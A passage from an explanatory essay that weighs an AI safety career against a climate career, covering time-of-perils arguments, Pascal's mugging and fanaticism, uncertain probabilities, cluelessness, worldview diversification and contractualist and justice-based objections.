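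Even a small chance of lasting safety greatly raises the expected value of reducing extinction risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries, and that it otherwise stays at 20%. Reducing the risk by one in a million then saves about 845,000 lives, 17 times as many as if the risk were sure to stay constant. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes the same argument with a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible and a 10% chance that humanity would otherwise live to reach it. These odds make preventing extinction a hundredth as valuable as it would be if survival were assured, but on the restricted estimate the same reduction still saves a million lives.

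Thorstad calls the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive, and has explained that he leaves readers to decide how probable the hypothesis is. A reader who puts it at 10% rather than zero should accept most of the longtermist's conclusion. But a commenter on *Contra Thorstad* points out that the longtermist case now requires AI that is dangerous enough to kill everyone and also, if people handle it well, powerful enough to remove nearly every other danger. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has no reason to accept this version of the case.

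The AI version of the hypothesis strengthens the case for AI safety more than the case for climate work. If it is true, safety researchers would be helping humanity through the transition that might make it secure, while climate workers would mostly be reducing a small risk in the period before that transition.

### Lasting climate damage short of extinction

Bressler counts climate deaths only up to 2100, but warming will continue after that. The IPCC estimated in 2013 that 15–40% of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the air for more than 1,000 years. It has since projected that even if warming stops at 2°C, sea level will rise by two to six metres over the next 2,000 years. *The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) includes preventing climate change among the ways to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

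On Bressler's hottest path, an extra million tonnes kills about eight people a year by the end of this century. If deaths continued at that rate, another 800 people would die each century, and after about 1,000 years the climate career would have saved 8,300 people, as many as the AI safety career. Anyone who holds a wide person-affecting view could then regard the careers as equally good, even with the optimistic AI inputs. Assuming a constant death rate is pessimistic, because people would probably adapt further or remove some of the carbon. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives. If extinction risk is 20% a century, the expected number of later deaths averted falls to about 3,200.

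Lost species are harder to replace, because life took millions of years to recover its diversity after past mass extinctions. A 2024 review by the biologist Mark Urban projected that about 5% of species would be at risk of extinction with 2.7°C of warming, close to what UNEP expects under current policies. If those species died out, every later generation would lose whatever they could have provided, from medicines to the pleasure of seeing them.

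On the total view, such losses could matter a great deal if they lasted. A million tonnes is a three-millionth of the century's emissions, so if climate change permanently lowered the value of every future life by about 1%, the climate career would do as much good as the sceptic's AI safety career. With the optimistic AI inputs, the climate career would do less good even if climate change destroyed the future's entire value. Even the 1% loss would have to last for a million years, through every change in technology and in where people live.

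*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) models how hard it is to make a predictable difference to the distant future, since later events can cancel an action's intended effects. In a forum discussion of an earlier version, *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, one reader concluded that catastrophes short of extinction deserve slightly less priority than he had thought. Human extinction would be irreversible, whereas later generations could repair some climate damage.

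Climate work might also help survivors rebuild after some other disaster. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that survivors of a collapse of civilisation might need easily accessible coal to industrialise again, so leaving it in the ground is a form of insurance. A hotter climate could also make farming harder for them. Neither career's total includes this benefit. Its size depends on how likely a collapse is and whether survivors could industrialise without coal. No pre-industrial society has yet done so on a large scale.

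## Objections from uncertain probabilities

Critics often compare the case for AI safety to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs anything they would give up on earth. They may mean that one worker's chance of preventing a catastrophe is too small to act on, that the numbers in the argument are guesses, or that nobody can tell whether the work will do good or harm in the long run. Someone can accept one of these objections and reject the others.

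### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents, or 100 livres, the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, or 20,000 livres. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks a stranger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

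The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 10¹⁸ of them. The expected gain is

$$10^{-16} \times 10^{18} = 100 \text{ happy days}$$

for the price of one, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

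Pascal could extend his doubt about the 20,000 livres to larger promises, since the more a stranger promises, the less likely he is to deliver. But this protects him only if his doubt grows at least as fast as the promise. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version without magic, in which a man in a pub asks for a pint, citing plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act could change it.

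Philosophers call the principle behind these stories fanaticism. For any sure benefit and any chance of winning above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the sure benefit. Anyone who ranks acts by expected lives saved, with no limit on how many lives can count, has to accept this principle.

### Why fanaticism is hard to reject

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that had less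 than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

Every theory of how to value gambles therefore has an unattractive implication. Either the whole series of trades is worth making (a "reckless" theory), or at some point it is right to refuse an enormous gain because of a tiny extra risk (a "timid" theory). The only alternative is to deny that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

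Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, prefers recklessness, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than a certain but modest one. He considers a donor who can save one life for certain by buying mosquito nets, or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. He shares the intuition that the nets are better, but distrusts it because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

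Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism has stranger consequences than accepting it. For example, doubling the value of every outcome in two gambles may change which gamble ranks higher. Anyone who wants to avoid that must accept that, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, an astronomical benefit at the lower probability is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Suppose there is a ceiling on how valuable a world can be, and extra lives count for less as the total approaches it. Another consequence is that how good a gamble is today would depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, which no living person can affect.

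But fanaticism has problems too. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a game in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the number of happy lives created doubles with every flip. The expected number is infinite, so a fanatic considers the unplayed game better than any result it could produce. After playing a slightly better version, the fanatic would therefore pay $100 to exchange the result for the original game, still unplayed. A fanatic who foresees this will pay $50 in advance to prevent the exchange, although declining all offers would cost nothing. Kosonen concludes that the debate is unresolved.

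The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people can set decision theory aside when huge values lead to paradoxes, since humans managed without it for most of their history.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Pascal could also keep his wallet by ignoring very small probabilities. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton proposes treating them as zero, however large the prize. Proposed thresholds differ widely. A summary of a Global Priorities Institute paper reports that Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance of a 56-year-old dying on a given day. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768, and Monton leaves the threshold to individual judgment, within reason.

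Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities works poorly for risks that people can divide into small parts. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Under Buffon's threshold, a pedestrian could ignore that risk every time, but over 80 years of daily crossings it adds up to about a one in five chance of serious injury.

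*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that people who ignore small probabilities can lose money through a series of trades that each look acceptable to them. Fanatics can be exploited in a similar way, so this result doesn't favour either side.

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that the case for reducing existential risk holds even if people ignore tiny probabilities. In her example, an asteroid is approaching Earth and people have many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. Launching them all would almost certainly stop the asteroid, but someone who ignores tiny probabilities and considers each defence separately would launch none. She suggests that people consider what a whole group can achieve, and cautiously estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000.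 A probability of 1 in 100,000 is large enough to count under Condorcet's threshold, but not under Buffon's.

A commenter on the summary objects that people who judge acts only by their consequences have no reason to care about the group's chance of success, because each of them controls only one career and the others will act the same way regardless.

### How small is one worker's chance?

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* rejects the comparison because people who work in AI safety put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10%, 20% or even 50%. Those estimates suggest that the danger need not be remote, but they don't measure one person's chance of preventing it. If a coin toss were going to decide humanity's fate, a stranger might offer to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of a bad result wouldn't make the stranger's claim more believable.

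The next table compares the chance that various acts make a difference. It uses the worked comparison for people alive today, Bressler's figure for the hotter path, and a formula for voting from *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*.

| Act | Chance of making the difference |
|---|---|
| A $5 million climate campaign that makes a law one percentage point likelier | 1 in 100 |
| Averting one tonne of carbon dioxide, if that prevents either one death or none | 1 in 4,434 |
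| An AI safety career, optimistic inputs | 1 in 1 million |
| Voting in an election with 10 million voters | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| An AI safety career that ties with the climate career | 1 in 37 million |
| An AI safety career, sceptical inputs | 1 in 260 million |

An AI safety worker's chance of preventing extinction is tiny, but on the optimistic inputs it is about as large as a voter's chance of deciding a big election. Many people consider voting worthwhile because the result affects millions of others. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that people routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures that few of them will ever face, and people don't regard this as a case of Pascal's mugging.

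Averting a single tonne of carbon dioxide is also unlikely to save a life. But a climate worker may avert a million tonnes, and the small effects of each tonne, spread across many heatwaves, add up to a fairly predictable total. The AI safety worker's effort is one large gamble, with a one-in-a-million chance of changing whether humanity survives. Someone who wants to be confident of saving a life therefore has a reason to choose climate work, though some of it, such as campaigning for a law, is a gamble too.

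Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that voting and reducing existential risk differ from Pascal's mugging. Pascal has no chance of the prize without the mugger, while humanity already has a substantial chance of surviving, which a safety worker raises slightly. Limiting the value of outcomes or ignoring the most extreme ones can justify Pascal's refusal to pay, but neither reliably makes it wrong to make a sacrifice for a small change in a middling probability. Tarsney proves that a rule against all such sacrifices conflicts with very weak principles, such as having no circular preferences. He recommends a middle position in which reason permits people either to take long odds or to refuse them.

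His earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), looks for a principled distinction between ordinary gambles and Pascal's. One option "stochastically dominates" another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. When people are already very unsure how the world will go, the option with the higher expected value often dominates. It does so less readily when its expected value depends on a tiny chance of a vast prize, so people would often be free to refuse Pascal's gamble but not an ordinary good bet.

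The objection from tiny probabilities is much stronger against some longtermist calculations than against the calculation for people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10¹⁸ future lives can come from a one-in-a-billion chance that people fill the solar system. Multiplying that by a worker's one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction gives 1 in 10¹⁵, only ten times better than the odds Pascal gave his mugger. The calculation for people alive today relies on far larger probabilities.

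### Shrinking uncertain estimates

In the comments on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, one reader suggests that the support for a probability matters more than its size. Astronomers might calculate from long observation that a tracking programme has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, and people could reasonably act on that, whereas a number someone more or less made up could be wrong by many powers of ten.

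Karnofsky's method addresses uncertain probabilities by combining an estimate with prior expectations. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he argued that donors who rely entirely on explicit formulas are often making a basic mistake. His method can be applied to the climate and AI safety careers from the worked comparison.

Suppose that, before seeing any estimate, someone expects a good ten-year career to save about 10 lives, give or take a factor of 10. The prior and the estimate are both easiest to handle as powers of ten. Let σₚ be the standard deviation of the prior in powers of ten, so a factor of 10 is 1 and a factor of 100 is 2, and let σₑ be the typical error of the estimate on the same scale. If both follow bell curves on that scale, the combined best guess is

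$$\log_{10}(\text{best guess}) = (1-w)\log_{10}(\text{prior}) + w\log_{10}(\text{estimate}), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

The weight *w* is close to one for a precise estimate and close to zero for a vague one.

| | Climate career | AI safety career |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated lives saved | 226 | 8,300 |
| Typical error of the estimate (assumed) | Factor of 3 | Factor of 100 |
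| Weight on the estimate | 81% | 20% |
| Combined best guess (median) | 127 | 38 |
| Combined expected value (mean) | 207 | 320 |

It is reasonable to assume an error of a factor of 100 for AI safety, since the highest and lowest estimates of what one researcher achieves differ by a factor of about 25,000, or about 160 on either side of the middle. With an error that large, the best guess favours climate work by more than three to one. Expected value still favours AI safety because it includes the small chance that the career saves many thousands of people, but the lead shrinks from a factor of 37 to about 1.5.

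The result depends on the assumed error and on the prior. The best guesses for the two careers are equal if the AI estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 19, while the expected values are equal only at a factor of about 1,300. If the prior assumes that good careers vary by a factor of 100 instead of 10, the best guess becomes 191 lives for climate work and 288 for AI safety. Karnofsky later spent much of his career on the risks of AI, so he evidently did not think his argument ruled out such work.

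When people compare many causes and choose the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. If ten causes were equally good and each estimate were typically off by a factor of ten, the highest estimate would be about 35 times too high. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's adjustment as a solution but argues that it replaces one hard problem with a harder one, because nobody knows the right prior.

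People can also discount weak reasoning without calculating anything. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes "cluster thinking", in which people are more hesitant to act when they are less sure of their reasoning, even if the final probabilities are the same. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* goes further and defends treating some low probabilities as zero.

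### Ambiguity aversion and Weitzman's fat tails

Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this, because red and black can't both be less than 50% likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) includes imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

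One way to model this ambiguity aversion is to judge each option by a weighted average of its worst and best plausible expected values. In the worked comparison, the climate career saves between 107 and 226 lives, and the AI safety career between 32 and 8,300. Someone who looks only at the worst case should choose climate work, but anyone who gives the best case more than about 1% of the weight should choose AI safety. But if the worst case for the AI career is that it causes 8,300 deaths, anyone who gives the worst case at least 49% of the weight should choose climate work.

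This calculation applies ambiguity aversion to the difference one person makes. Tarsney argues that people should care about how the world turns out, whoever deserves the credit. An ambiguity-averse person who agrees might want to reduce the danger from AI because nobody knows how large it is, much as people buy insurance.

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, made a similar argument for climate action in 2009. Based on studies of the time, he put the chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C at 5%. He described the probabilities as having a "fat tail", meaning that they fall slowly as outcomes become more extreme. If, for example, each further degree of warming is half as likely as the previous one but does three times the damage, it adds 1.5 times as much to the expected damage, and the total has no limit. Weitzman called his result the "dismal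 theorem", and argued that standard economic models could badly understate the value of cutting emissions.

William Nordhaus, who created DICE, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including losses that grow without limit as people approach total ruin. A count of people alive today can't exceed 8.3 billion, so its expected value is finite. The evidence on warming has also improved, and in 2021 the IPCC concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause 2°C to 5°C of warming.

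Weitzman recognised that his reasoning could apply to other dangers, including runaway computer systems. Someone who cites deep uncertainty as a reason to cut emissions therefore can't consistently use it to dismiss the danger from AI. But his argument concerns how much society should spend on preventing a disaster, and doesn't show that one more safety researcher would make the disaster less likely.

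### Cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost any act may affect who is born in later centuries, so Lenman argued that an act's foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total and a poor guide to whether it is right.

Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that many unforeseeable effects should cancel out in expectation. A bandit deciding whether to spare a woman has no more reason to think that sparing her will lead to a tyrant than that killing her will. Greaves was more troubled by cases of what she called complex cluelessness, in which people have reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no good way to weigh them. For example, malaria nets save children, which may change how fast a population grows, and that could help or harm later generations.

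Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that deep uncertainty could undermine rankings of causes. He represents this uncertainty as a set of reasonable probability estimates and considers a rule under which one option beats another only if it does better on every estimate. He argues that the long-run effects of charity are so hard to judge that the rule may not even rank malaria nets above granting the wishes of seriously ill children.

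On the optimistic inputs, if safety work has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing equal harm, the expected effect of an AI safety career is to save 8,300 × 0.4, or 3,320, lives. If the chance of helping is 45% and the chance of harm is 55%, the expected effect is to lose 830 lives. Someone who finds both chances of helping reasonable can't rank the AI career above or below a climate career that saves 226 lives. Either choice is then permissible, which defeats the claim that some climate workers *should* move, although they would do nothing wrong by moving.

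If only people alive today count, cluelessness weakens the case for AI safety more than the case for climate work. Researchers are confident that lower emissions mean less warming, and they can measure many of the deaths that heat causes. Safety work may do harm by making AI more useful or regulators less worried, so even its main effect could be bad. Tarsney adds that if history is sensitive to very small changes, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one.

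For a longtermist the comparison is less clear. Climate policy changes who is born, how fast countries grow and how much electricity costs. Cheap clean power would save lives, but it would also make data centres easier to run and might bring dangerous AI sooner. If AI will largely determine humanity's future, such side effects could outweigh the lives that climate work saves. Safety researchers at least work directly on the event that matters most on this view. But they also must assume that humanity's survival would be good overall, and Kosonen thinks there is a non-negligible chance that suffering makes the world's total value negative.

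### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving responds to such uncertainty with worldview diversification, an idea Karnofsky set out in 2016, when he ran the organisation. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that leads to particular priorities, such as the belief that future generations matter as much as people alive now. The grantmaker gives substantial money to each worldview it finds highly plausible, instead of giving everything to the one with the highest expected value.

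Karnofsky's reasons included diminishing returns within each worldview and fairness. People who hold different worldviews, and don't know which of them will have the best opportunities, might agree in advance to share the money. He also argued that a funder with staff in several fields can change direction more easily if it turns out to be wrong.

In practice, Coefficient Giving relies on judgment to split its money among causes, including global health, farm animal welfare, AI and pandemics. In 2018 Karnofsky expected at least half of the money to go to longtermist causes and about a tenth to "straightforward charity", such as proven health programmes.

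Separate budgets prevent one theory from deciding everything. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) gives the example of a robot, FROBO, that is unsure which moral theory is right. Under one theory, to which it gives a 1% chance, its two options are worth −10,000 and −1,000. Weighted by 1%, the difference of 9,000 becomes 90, which is enough to outweigh a theory with the other 99% if the options differ by less than about 91 under that theory. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that anyone who weighs theories of value by expected utility, and gives any credence to a reckless one, has to be reckless. A longtermist worldview could dominate in the same way, and a fixed budget limits its share of resources.

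Critics who accept expected value reasoning object that the limit is arbitrary. If one worldview's grants do 1,000 times as much expected good as another's, equal budgets waste nearly half of what the money could achieve. Nuño Sempere argued in 2023 that fixed yearly budgets can also leave every worldview worse off. Suppose AI grants are twice as effective this year as next, while health grants are equally effective in both years. The two programmes could agree that the AI safety programme will spend more now and the global health programme more later. AI safety would gain and global health would lose nothing, but separate yearly budgets rule out the exchange.

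A profession can divide its workers between causes much as a foundation divides a grant budget, which is harder for one person to do with a career. If a thousand climate workers each gave a 20% chance to the worldview that favours AI safety, dividing them in proportion to that probability would send 200 to AI safety and leave 800 where they are. Ideally, the 200 would be those best suited to the new work, even if others were more convinced by the argument.

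## Objections from justice and from what a count of lives leaves out

In the optimistic example, the AI safety career saves 8,300 lives and the climate career saves 226. Both figures add up chances and losses across people, which some philosophers think nobody should do. Others object that people have obligations to each other regardless of the totals, or that a count of deaths omits much of what climate change and AI could destroy.

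### Adding lives across people

In 1977 the American philosopher John Taurek described six people who will die without a certain drug. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would flip a coin to give all six an equal chance. He argued that nobody suffers five deaths, and that the one who needs the whole supply would lose as much as any of the others.

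If Taurek is right, the number of lives either career would save is not a reason to choose it. Few philosophers accept his view, because it also implies flipping a coin to decide between saving one person and saving a million.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is more moderate. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if we can't justify it to each person by principles that no one could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so their small complaints can't be added together. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's loss would be comparable to his pain.

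Scanlon lets numbers matter when the losses are equally serious. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or two, and treats the choice as a tie, the second of the two can complain that their presence made no difference. The rescuer should therefore save the two. Since careers in climate change and AI safety both prevent deaths, Scanlon's view is easier to reconcile than Taurek's with comparing them by the number of lives saved.

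*Numbers without aggregation* (2023) reaches a similar result by arguing that people whose lives are at stake have a claim to a say in the rescue, so rescuers should do what those people would decide if each had an equal vote. On the optimistic inputs, most people alive would gain more from the AI safety career and might vote for it. But their votes would depend on whether they believed the warnings about AI, and the unborn victims of warming would have no vote.

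### Each person's risk, or who dies in the end

Contractualists also disagree about when to measure a person's complaint. Some measure it by the person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed (the "ex ante" view), and others by what finally happens to that person (the "ex post" view).

Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in 2015 with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children, and the government can make only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children will die if the government chooses the second vaccine, and on the ex post view each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a limp. But a parent thinking only of their own child might well prefer the second vaccine. Frick argues that if it is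 the better bet for every child, the government can justify it to each of them.

The ex ante view can favour AI safety, because everyone alive bears the risk of extinction. The optimistic AI safety career lowers each person's risk of death by one in a million, while the climate career lowers it by an average of one in 37 million. But contractualists compare the strongest individual claims rather than averages. If the 226 people whom the climate career saves all come from a group of 50 million in hot, poor places, that career lowers each member's risk by about 4.5 in a million, so they have a stronger claim to climate work than anyone has to AI safety work. The two careers tie if the group numbers 226 million, or 113 million if half of the people saved are not yet born.

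The ex post view is more favourable to climate work. A climate worker who moves to AI safety can be almost certain that some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and that the new work will save nobody. But if the worker stays, and the catastrophe happens when one more researcher would have stopped it, 8.3 billion people have the same complaint. An ex post contractualist needs some way to account for how unlikely that is.

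Both views have awkward results. Suppose a rescue service can either save a trapped climber who will otherwise certainly die, or repair a railing and save ten of the million people who walk past it. The repair gives each walker only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being saved, so the climber's claim is far stronger than any walker's. The ex ante view therefore favours the climber, even though nine more people die. By the same reasoning, a doctor who can save one dying patient has a better reason to stay at work than to take up a career in climate change or AI safety.

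### Broome's duties of justice

A surgeon could kill a healthy visitor and use the visitor's organs to save five patients. This would save four lives on balance, but it would still be wrong. Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, uses this case to distinguish duties of goodness, which are duties to improve the world, from duties of justice, which people owe to particular individuals who have a right to have them fulfilled. He makes the same distinction in his book *Climate Matters*.

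Broome argues that people in rich countries do an injustice to others by emitting greenhouse gases. If so, they owe it to those others to cut their emissions, and they can't meet that obligation by doing more good elsewhere, just as someone who owes a neighbour $100 can't settle the debt by giving $1,000 to a hospital.

The harm from one person's emissions is small but not trivial. In 2012 Broome used a rough calculation that a typical person born in a rich country in 1950 shortens other people's lives by some months in total. *How much harm does each of us do?* (Broome 2021) revised the estimate for an average American to six or seven years if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. Bressler's death rates give 1.4 to 2.9 years, again assuming that each victim loses ten years of life.

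This duty applies to a person's emissions, not their career. Broome thinks people should bring their net emissions to zero, mostly by offsetting, which means paying someone else to prevent or remove an equal amount. He put the price at around $10 a tonne. An average American emits about 1,270 tonnes over a lifetime. Offsetting that would cost $12,700 at Broome's price, or $127,000 at $100 a tonne, the cost of reliable direct action. The climate career in the worked comparison averts 1,270 tonnes in less than five days.

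A climate lawyer who offsets her emissions therefore does nobody an injustice by moving to AI safety. She stops preventing harm that other people cause, which is a matter of goodness. Broome's argument about goodness counts against climate work, at least as a use of private money. He calculates that a few hundred dollars a year spent on offsets extends people's lives by a day or two, while a tuberculosis charity could use the same money to give someone years or decades. He thinks individuals can best help solve the climate problem by pressing the government to act. Many people can do that without making it their job.

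Governments are in a different position because they have enough resources to both treat tuberculosis and control climate change. Broome thinks their duty to limit warming for the sake of future people is a duty of goodness, since climate policy changes who will be born. Bou-Habib, in *Climate Matters for Future People*, objects that this gives too little weight to the effects on those people. If he is right, governments have a stronger duty to employ climate workers, but no particular worker has a duty to stay.

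Offsetting may not fully satisfy justice. A tonne emitted in Texas and a tonne prevented in Kenya may affect different people, so the person harmed by the emissions might gain nothing from the offset. That would make the duty harder to meet, but it would still be about emissions. *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All Things Considered* treats it as a "pro tanto" duty, which always counts but can be outweighed by other reasons. Someone who has to fly to negotiate an AI treaty might then be right to go, even though the flight harms people.

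### Whether AI developers have a parallel duty

Broome lists seven features that together make emissions unjust. Most of them apply to building AI that could kill people:

| Feature | Emissions by rich people | Building dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| They do the harm rather than fail to prevent it | Yes | Yes, if their system causes a catastrophe |
| The harm is serious | Yes | Yes, but it may never happen |
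| They know about it | Yes | Many leading developers have warned of it |
| They don't compensate the victims | Yes | Nobody could compensate the dead |
| They benefit from it themselves | Mostly | Yes, though the public may benefit too |
| The victims don't do them similar harm | Yes | Yes, though developers share the danger |
| They could easily avoid it | Yes, by offsetting | They could stop, but rivals might continue |

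The main difference between emitters and AI developers is that emitters do harm, while developers impose a risk of it. Many people think that imposing a serious risk on others wrongs them even if no harm follows, as when a drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone. On that view, AI companies owe it to everyone else to make their systems safe or not build them.

An AI company could try to meet this duty the way an emitter offsets its carbon, by paying for safety research that removes as much risk as its products add. But nobody can measure either amount. The duty also falls on AI companies and the people who work for them, so it gives a climate lawyer no special reason to move to AI safety. The duty is a better argument for making AI companies pay for safety work that charities now fund.

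### Priority to the people who are worst off

The people who die from climate change are mostly poor and have emitted little. The economist Lucas Chancel estimated that the poorer half of humanity caused about 12% of emissions in 2019, while the richest tenth caused almost half.

A simple count gives every life the same weight. Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, argues that this neglects the people in greatest need. In one of his examples, a donor can pay for a programme that lifts literate men in cities out of poverty, or one that helps illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside. A donor who cares only about total welfare will choose the first because it raises welfare more, and donors who keep choosing this way will never reach the poorest.

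Suppose that saving someone in extreme poverty counts *w* times as much as saving anyone else, and that everyone the climate career saves is in that position. About a tenth of humanity lives in extreme poverty, so a tenth of the *A* lives that an AI safety career saves count extra too. The climate career does more good if

$$226w > A(0.1w + 0.9).$$

If the AI safety career saves 830 lives, climate work is better when *w*, the weight given to saving an extremely poor person relative to anyone else, is above about 5. If the AI safety career saves 8,300, climate work isn't better at any value of *w*, because 830 of those people are extremely poor, which is more than the climate career saves in total. Giving priority to the poorest can therefore reverse the ranking only if an AI safety career saves fewer than 2,260 people.

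Equality favours climate work more clearly, because warming widens the gap between rich and poor, whereas extinction would affect everyone alike. Gabriel suggests using equality and priority as tie-breakers when estimates of welfare are too close to decide between options. 80,000 Hours would consider a 37-fold lead closer to a tie than a clear win, so a tie-breaker might decide the choice in favour of climate work. It would also favour particular kinds of climate work, such as protecting people in the least developed countries from heat and hunger.

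*Effective altruism*, a 2017 reply to Gabriel by John Halstead and his co-authors, rejects the view that the movement is utilitarianism applied to health and poverty. Effective altruists can give extra weight to the poorest. The argument for AI safety usually doesn't include this weighting, however, so anyone who applies it has to redo the calculation.

The philosopher Alice Crary makes a harsher criticism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She argues that people who rank dangers by their chance of causing extinction end up treating present climate deaths as relatively unimportant. Those deaths, and the loss of homes and communities, fall mostly on racialised and Indigenous groups whose vulnerability results from past injustice. Her criticism is strongest against the longtermist version of the argument, in which future people outnumber everyone alive. The version based on people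 alive today gives a farmer in Bangladesh the same weight as a programmer in California, but Crary would still object that equal weights leave out why the farmer is in danger.

### Collective action and institutions

The value of one extra worker depends on what everyone else is doing, which the calculation takes as fixed. *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, Srinivasan's 2015 review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, treats that assumption as a political choice. She argues that people who reason this way look for the best small improvement an individual can make while the rest of the world carries on as usual. In her view, they don't ask how power works or what a class or a community could do together. She describes how MacAskill valued one Oxford student's attempt to enter Parliament at £8 million, using a one in thirty chance of success, and doubts that anyone could calculate a similar figure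 for becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary.

Critics also accuse effective altruists of measurability bias, a preference for results that are easy to measure. Gabriel thinks that relying on randomised trials may have led them to overlook campaigning, which is hard to test that way. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Crary 2021) gives the example of a group that rates animal charities. Of the eight farm-animal charities it recommended in 2019, six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and only two focused on changing the system.

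Measurability bias can't explain a preference for AI safety, though, because progress is much easier to measure in climate work. Srinivasan's complaint about taking the world as given is more relevant.

Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replies that this criticism either fails or is compatible with effective altruism. If political reform is the best use of someone's time, effective altruists should recommend it. If it has almost no chance of success, it is hard to see why anyone should choose it over work that helps. Berkey adds that effective altruists who work on existential risk already accept a low chance of success when the possible benefit is large enough. Critics who prefer political reform that is unlikely to succeed need a reason to prioritize it over both preventing extinction and distributing mosquito nets.

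Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, defends a similar view with a story about a lake in which hundreds of children are drowning. Volunteers are building a fence around it, but one more builder would make no difference because there are already enough or there will be too few even with one more. A volunteer who becomes a lifeguard instead will save several children. Freiman concludes that it would be wrong to work on the fence, even though the fence is the real solution.

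The story is a poor defence of AI safety, because preventing an AI catastrophe is also a collective project in which one more person will almost certainly make no difference. If that justified leaving the fence, it would also justify leaving AI safety for a malaria charity. Someone who counts a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction also has to count a campaigner's small chance of being the one who gets a climate law passed.

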